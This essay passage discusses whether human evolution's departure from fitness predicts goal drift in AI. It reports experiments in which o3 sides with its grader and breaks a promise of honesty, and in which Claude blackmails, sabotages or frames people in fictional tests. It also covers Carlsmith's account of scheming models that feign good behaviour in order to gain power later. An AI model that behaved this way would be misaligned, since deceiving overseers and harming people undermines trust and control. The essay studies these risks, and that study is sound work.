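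Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that we can infer from this which traits will spread. The conditions can be met regardless of who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, since an aggressive dog may be put down or kept from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers both breeding and blind selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

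The disagreement depends on how much AI systems gain by breaking the law and how often someone catches them. Suppose systems that break the law when they can get away with it spread 5% faster each year than law-abiding ones. If they start with 1% of the market, they will have half of it after about 94 years, or in under eight years if the 5% advantage is monthly. But if regulators also catch and remove one in twenty of them in each period, their number relative to law-abiding systems is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 each time, and they slowly disappear. Selection operates in both cases, but it favors lawbreaking only in the first.

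Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard AI is domesticated too. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with its rivals. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI systems to kill. Their criterion allows for degrees, and they note that many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. As AI systems do more of the designing and training of their successors, human control over AI may become more like human control over cats.

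AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be feral in this sense, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be very dangerous. They worry less about competition in ordinary markets. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to make it less safe.

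These examples are encouraging only to the extent that buyers can recognize a dangerous product. Everyone can see that a plane has crashed, but the users of an AI system see its answers and usually can't see whether it would behave differently with more power. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that would help an AI system spread, and a market will select for either when users can't tell the difference.

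Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. They reply that this is close to circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide it. That reply works against Hendrycks, who needs selection to explain where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't address the broader worry about deception, because an AI could have a reason to hide any goal its developers would remove, even one as harmless in itself as finishing a task. Boudry and Friederich set aside arguments of that kind at the start and say that deception could be catastrophic even without natural selection.

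### The agent that ran past the coin

Breeding and markets are still analogies, or at most partial examples. Experiments on AI systems test the second link directly.

An early experiment used CoinRun, a video game where an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the far right of the level. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skillfully, but ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. Højmark and colleagues call this a famous example of a system that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

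In another game from the same work, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was worth picking up. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Keys were only a means to a reward, but the agents seem to have learned to value them for their own sake, much as people enjoy food apart from its effect on fitness.

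These results fit the weak version of the argument from evolution, that trained goals may drift by an unknown amount. The reward was exactly what the programmers wanted, so the failures came from the inner gap. The results don't support the strong version, that goals will by default drift catastrophically. The agents did well in training on levels where two goals were impossible to tell apart, and then pursued one of the two. Placing the coin randomly in even a few percent of the training levels made them much better at reaching it. The agents were also small networks, and nobody showed that they searched through plans, so they may not have been mesa-optimizers.

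### Models that side with the grader

A language model can have a proxy goal that varied training doesn't expose. A model that aims to do whatever the grader rewards will do well on any training task, including new ones added to detect that aim. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this aim by changing what models believed about their graders.

They trained a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, because if they just told it what the grader wanted, it might not believe them or might realize it was being tested. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users preferred to write out a loop. A second copy of the model read documents that said the reverse. The documents described what the grader and the users liked, but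 never how AI models responded, so the models had no responses to imitate.

The researchers learned from early trials that the grader's preferences had to conflict with someone else's. If a model learns only that graders like compact lists, it may infer that users like them too, and write them to help the users. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that European law favored compact lists and concluded that the leaders must agree with the law.

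The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature f, such as compact lists. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be that rate when the grader G wants the feature and the other party D does not, and let R(G_¬f, D_f) be the rate when their wishes are reversed. Then

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f),

where the logit of a rate is its log-odds. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, and in a test with short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

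They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for ability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and set users, leaders and European law against one another. So training didn't simply make the models more responsive to anything they had read.

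In the most worrying test, a model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and then could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

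In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that graders reward finishing the task, plausibly because it already expected this of graders. In a separate experiment, the researchers examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86 points.

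These results confirm the conclusion of the argument from evolution, that a trained AI may not do what people intend. But they don't follow the human pattern, in which evolution produced people who care about food, sex and children and mostly ignore fitness. The late version of o3 paid close attention to its grader, like a person who looked up what increases fitness and then did it. If the model really was pursuing the grader's approval, then the inner gap (between its goal and what training rewarded) was small, and the harm came from the outer gap (between what training rewarded and what people intended).

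The results fit the weak version's forecast but not its reasoning, and they don't show the catastrophic drift of the strong version. When the late version of the model believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise 91% of the time. But a model that tracks the grader has nothing else to keep it honest when no grader is present or the grader is easy to fool. The experiment also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. It might want approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, or it might only have a strong habit of meeting whatever standard seems to apply.

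In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to using the word "goal" for both evolved creatures and AI systems. He says evolved creatures have drives that they can't give up and that stay the same across contexts, and that people wrongly assume AI systems will be like this. The late version of o3 partly supports his view, since it had no fixed drive to lie or to tell the truth. But its tendency to side with the grader appeared across many tasks and grew with training, so a model without humanlike drives can still be consistent in a way that causes trouble.

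### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct a fault they had found in Claude Sonnet 4. In three fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material.

| Further training | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
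|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because most of the misbehavior remained, even though every example in that set showed an AI turning down a temptation much like the ones in the tests. Adding the reasons to the examples removed most of the misbehavior. The set of advice examples worked as well as the best of the other sets with about one twenty-eighth of the material, even though the user had the dilemma in these examples and the AI only talked about it.

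The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it while consulting the relevant part of its constitution. Without the revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

A low score on these tests could mean that a model had learned only to pass them, so the researchers also ran a broader automated audit of situations unlike those in training. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice did better. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas that resembled the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not been trained on such dilemmas.

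Kutasov and colleagues explain the original fault in a way that has no parallel in evolution. They think that when training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from human writing. It may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as AI characters in science fiction often do. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

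The improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it wasn't a hard test of whether good behavior survives rewards that favor cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it.

This is evidence against the strong version for models of this kind, because some training carried over to situations quite unlike those in the training. It also supports the weak version, since the original models departed from what Anthropic wanted and the most obvious remedy hardly worked. Evolution has no counterpart to the remedy that did work, because natural selection can't give an organism reasons or check whether the organism has understood them.

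Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The results of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this. Training on close copies of the tests had narrow effects, though training on advice had broader ones.

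Lindsey's statement fits the weak version too. If training has little effect outside the situations it covers, developers can't assume that good behavior in one setting will continue in another. But a model that training failed to change may just behave as it did before, which doesn't imply that it is pursuing something disastrous. How bad its behavior is depends on what it learned from human writing and from its other rewards.

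## Whether departures add up from one level to the next

In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), and again in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story involving genes, a person and a machine that the person builds. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to spend four hundred years frozen in a capsule that needs constant power and protection. The sleeper could put the capsule in a fixed installation on a good site, as a plant stays where it takes root, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway there. The alternative is a giant robot that carries the capsule around and looks for energy and safety, as an animal does.

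The sleeper can't give orders, so the robot has to make its own plans. It will meet robots that guard other sleepers and compete for the same energy, and it will have to judge quickly which ones to trust. It will set smaller goals that seem likely to keep the sleeper alive, and these may lead it into projects that last a century. Another robot may persuade it to give up its mission for a different one. All its goals will descend from those the sleeper installed, but it may not keep serving the sleeper.

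Dennett thinks people are related to their genes as the robot is to the sleeper. If so, a person who builds such a robot adds a third level, and the robot's goals could be even further from what spreads genes than the person's are.

### Whose purposes they are

Dennett was writing about intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Some philosophers hold that machines have it only secondhand. A shopping list is about milk because the person who wrote it wanted milk, and on this view whatever a computer represents likewise gets its meaning from people. Dennett calls the corresponding view of the robot "client centrism", because it treats the sleeper as the source of all the robot's purposes, however far they have drifted.

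Dennett means the story to make client centrism hard to accept. If the robot's purposes are borrowed because someone built it to serve other ends, then people's purposes are borrowed too, from their genes. He recommends concluding instead that people's purposes are their own, and that a sufficiently sophisticated robot's can be as well. He says human purposes originally come from genes, but people can use experience and culture to become almost entirely independent of their genes.

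He also argues that a thing's origin doesn't permanently fix what it is for. His example is a coin detector from an American vending machine, which also accepts Panama's quarter-balboa because that coin has the same size and weight as a US quarter. If the detector is used in Panama, its owners there will count accepting a US quarter as a mistake, although the mechanism hasn't changed.

The philosopher Fred Dretske objected that a machine might acquire purposes of its own by dealing with the world, but couldn't have them when it was first made. Dennett replied that no single moment divides borrowed purposes from real ones, just as no single birth marks the start of a new species. He cares more about whether the machine can respond flexibly to whatever happens next.

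In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls being surprised that philosophers dismissed the idea of people as survival machines for genes, because the biology behind it is uncontroversial. But someone can accept the biology and still deny that it makes human purposes derivative. Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* that natural selection doesn't explain human purposes the way a programmer's design explains what a program is supposed to do.

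One of Nanay's reasons comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that selection removes variants but never creates them. Suppose a cat has sharp teeth because it inherited a mutation that arose in its mother. Its blunt-toothed uncle died young, but the cat would have had the same teeth if he had lived. Other philosophers reply that many rounds of selection together do help explain why animals have their traits, so Dennett's argument at least depends on a disputed claim.

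Nanay's other reason is independent of that dispute. Selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, not on the person's own heart. To conclude that this heart is for pumping blood, we have to say that it is the same type of thing as the earlier ones. We can't classify it by function, because the function is what we were trying to explain. Shape doesn't work either, since a malformed heart is still a heart, and common descent would put an eagle's wing in the same type as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. A programmer's design raises no such problem, so Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which a person's is not.

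This is a reasonable objection to Dennett's claim that the two cases are exactly alike. It is weaker when applied to trained AI, because nobody writes a trained network's goals, so its makers' intentions explain its purposes less completely than a programmer's intentions explain a program's. Neither philosopher's view settles whether the sleeper can rely on the robot, because the robot may protect the capsule or walk off a cliff whether its purposes are its own or borrowed.

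### Two departures can cancel

Departures don't necessarily add up, because an AI could differ from people in a way that brings it back toward fitness or takes it further away.

Correlations can illustrate this. Take a fixed set of situations and give each one three scores: how much it adds to fitness, how much people want it and how much an AI favors it. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. If fitness and human goals correlate at a, and human goals and the AI's goals correlate at b, then the correlation c between fitness and the AI's goals must satisfy

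ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.8, this gives 0.64 ± 0.36, so c can be anything from 0.28 to 1.

The blog post *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains the geometry. Each set of scores is like an arrow, and the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If human goals are 37 degrees from fitness and the AI's goals turn another 37 degrees in the same direction, the AI's goals end up 74 degrees from fitness, a correlation of 0.28. If the AI's goals turn 37 degrees back instead, they line up exactly with fitness again.

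| Correlation at each link | Lowest possible between fitness and AI | If the two departures are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

When both correlations equal a, the lower bound is 2a² − 1. As *when is correlation transitive* points out, both must therefore exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the ends of the chain are positively correlated. If both are 0.7, the AI's goals could still be very slightly negatively correlated with fitness.

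Suppose that fitness depends only on children, and that people give children a weight of 0.8 and leisure a weight of 0.6. (Assume that the amounts of children, leisure and music vary independently across the situations, and by the same amount.) Human goals then correlate with fitness at 0.8. Here are three AIs that depart from human goals to the same degree:

| What the AI gives weight to | Correlation with human goals | Correlation with fitness |
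|---|---|---|
| Children only | 0.8 | 1 |
| Children 0.64, leisure 0.48, music 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Children 0.28, leisure 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

The AI that cares only about children has completely undone the human departure from fitness, but people would have no reason to be pleased, since it would push them to have larger families than they want. How far an AI's goals depart from fitness is therefore a poor guide to how well it serves people. An AI that matched human goals perfectly would correlate with fitness at exactly 0.8, as human goals do.

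### When an optimizer looks for extremes

A correlation summarizes a fixed set of situations, most of which have little effect on it individually. An optimizer looks for the highest-scoring option, which may be unlike the rest.

This isn't always a problem. If the AI's scores and people's scores follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, the AI's favorite out of a million options will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by the AI's standard and about 3.9 by people's, which is still excellent.

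But suppose that people and an AI give identical scores to 999 options, with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and every score between −3 and 3. The AI scores one more option at 10, and people score it at −5. The correlation between their scores across all 1,000 options is still 0.89. An AI that chose at random would pick the bad option about once in 1,000 tries, while one that searches for its highest score will pick it every time.

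The bounds take the set of situations as given, but the bad option may lie outside that set. In the maze example, doors and redness correlated perfectly until a blue door appeared. The bounds show that drift needn't add up, but they aren't a suitable way to estimate how safe an AI would be.

### Four ways the chain could end

An AI can be faithful to people or not, and human genes can survive or die out, so there are four possible outcomes.

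| | Human gene copies continue | Human gene copies end |
|---|---|---|
| AI faithful to people | People use AI to live as they like and go on having children | AI helps people leave DNA behind because they want to |
| AI unfaithful to people | People survive, but under conditions they wouldn't choose | People die out against their will |

The top right outcome is the one we wouldn't expect from looking at two levels alone. Some people already hope to move their minds into computers or into bodies that don't run on DNA. If enough people came to want this and a faithful AI made it possible, no gene copies would be left, even though the AI had done just what people asked. The failure by the standard of fitness would come entirely from the human departure, with the AI only supplying the means, so a less helpful AI might have left more gene copies.

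In the bottom left outcome, an AI might keep people the way farmers keep cattle, or as a curiosity. This outcome could score as highly on Cannell's count of gene copies as the one above it, where people are free.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how an AI population could end up in either of the bottom two. In the model, each AI system either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends everything on copying itself. Systems with the same weights and infrastructure tend to fail together, and people then decide which to restore. If people mostly restore those that helped them, a family of AI systems that helps copies itself more slowly in normal times but is more likely to be restored after a shared failure, so natural selection among AI systems can favor some helpfulness.

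Selection favors helpfulness only if people can tell which systems helped and the systems still need people to restore them. If people's accuracy in judging this is below a certain threshold, selection favors no helpfulness, even if the systems can't recover by themselves. The same is true once the systems can recover well enough by themselves, even if people judge perfectly.

Selection may also favor some helpfulness, but not enough to keep the human population from shrinking. If AI still needs people, it becomes more exposed to failures as their number falls. AI then becomes less common and does less harm to people, so under the model's assumptions it can't reduce the human population to zero. AI that can grow without human help can drive people extinct. So an AI population may keep some concern for people, as people have kept some of the desires that once served fitness, and still bring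 about the worst of the four outcomes.

The model is a set of assumptions about selection among future AI systems, not a set of observations. But unlike a simple chain, it allows AI, the third level, to affect evolution, the first. People's choices already affect which human genes spread, and a powerful AI's choices could affect whether human genes spread at all.

### Why people judge the two departures differently

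Someone who decides against a third child has no reason to regret the loss of fitness, because fitness was never their goal and natural selection doesn't want anything. Dennett finds it inspiring that people can go beyond their genes. But the person who decided against the child still has good reason to worry about an AI that departs from what people want.

This may look like favoritism, since an AI that had drifted from human goals would presumably approve of its own drift too, judging by the goals it ended up with. That is a good reason not to treat people's approval of the human departure as a sign that such departures turn out well. People judge the human departure by standards it gave them, and nothing ensures that another departure would satisfy those standards.

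But nobody was worse off because people failed to care about fitness as such, whereas people could lose their lives or their freedom because an AI failed to care about them. Dennett's analogy between genes and the sleeper fails here, because the sleeper is a person who wants to wake up, while genes don't want anything. The analogy may still correctly describe how a machine comes to have purposes of its own.

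The difference in judgment doesn't affect how likely drift is. Someone can be delighted that humans don't maximize fitness and still count it as evidence that AI may not do what its makers want. The difference does affect how much drift is tolerable. People have no reason to fear a departure that does them no harm, such as an AI's fondness for prime numbers.

### One finished link

The three-level chain provides one case of drift, from evolution to humans, and a process from humans to AI that is still under way. The experiments on CoinRun agents and versions of o3 are early results from this second link, but nobody has yet seen what an AI would do with as much power over people as people have over other species.

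If such an AI did depart from human goals, its departure wouldn't be independent of the human departure from fitness, which determined what AI developers are trying to convey. Human goals are numerous and often conflict, so they are harder to write down than a count of descendants, which makes AI more likely to drift from them. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of those goals, and developers know that humans departed from fitness. Both of these make drift less likely. Because these influences work in opposite directions, there is no simple way to calculate the rate of drift at one link from the rate at the other.

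Only a species that can plan could ask whether natural selection produces planners, so the existence of human planners tells us little about how often selection produces them. The same doubt doesn't apply to what planners want, because a species that cared only about fitness could also have studied its own evolution, and would have found no departure from fitness. The human record is therefore evidence about drift in planners' goals, but it is a single case.

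### People under continued selection

Humans have understood natural selection for only a few generations, but AI training may continue for a great many steps after a model works out how its trainers are shaping it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a version of human evolution to explore what those steps might do.

Suppose a model understands its training but has a goal that doesn't quite earn the highest reward. Further training could improve its score by moving the goal closer to what training rewards. For example, a model that wants round gold things might come to want gold coins if those are what training rewards. Training could also give the model an ambitious long-term goal, with almost any content. Such a model might score well now so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith calls a model that does this a schemer.

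If selection kept working on people who understood it, it might strengthen the desire many already have for children and a flourishing family line, until people valued something very close to fitness. Or it might turn modest, short-term values into ambitious ones. Someone who now wants to be kind to the people nearby could come to want to improve the entire far future, as some people already do. If having many descendants were the main way to influence that future, such people would have many descendants for that reason. Carlsmith finds it plausible that groups with long time horizons would eventually dominate, and thinks that many of the groups that have come closest to maximizing reproduction are somewhat like this.

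Both populations would have large families and would look the same in a census. They would behave differently only once the ambitious people had enough power to stop needing descendants. Similarly, a scheming AI's choices could correlate perfectly with human wishes throughout training, whatever the AI wanted.

Carlsmith doesn't think the analogy settles which of the two changes training would make. Earlier training has already pushed the model toward the rewarded goal, so that goal may be close by. But a great many ambitious goals would produce a schemer, and one of them may be closer. Similarly, if there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. But a model's goals may be a tangle of habits and impulses formed on short tasks, rather than a separate part that training can swap out. In that case, turning the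 whole tangle toward long-term power may take much more work than correcting it slightly. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human-level model that understands its situation, pursues goals coherently and has gone through standard training on varied, lengthy real-world tasks.

Carlsmith also says that the comparison with evolution fails in places, because it makes evolution more like machine learning than it was. In the comparison, selection acts on entire human brains, whereas real selection acts on genes, and the problem of how a genome could encode a value is set aside. Those brains also already contain the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which none of our ancestors had.

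These flaws affect how much the human departure from fitness can predict about AI. Carlsmith thinks it is easier to imagine humans valuing something quite close to fitness if selection had worked on whole brains that already contained the concept of fitness. Language model training comes closer to meeting both conditions, so the human record may exaggerate how far a trained AI's goals will depart from the training objective. But training that acts so directly on a mind could also produce an ambitious planner of a kind that natural selection, working through genes, could not.
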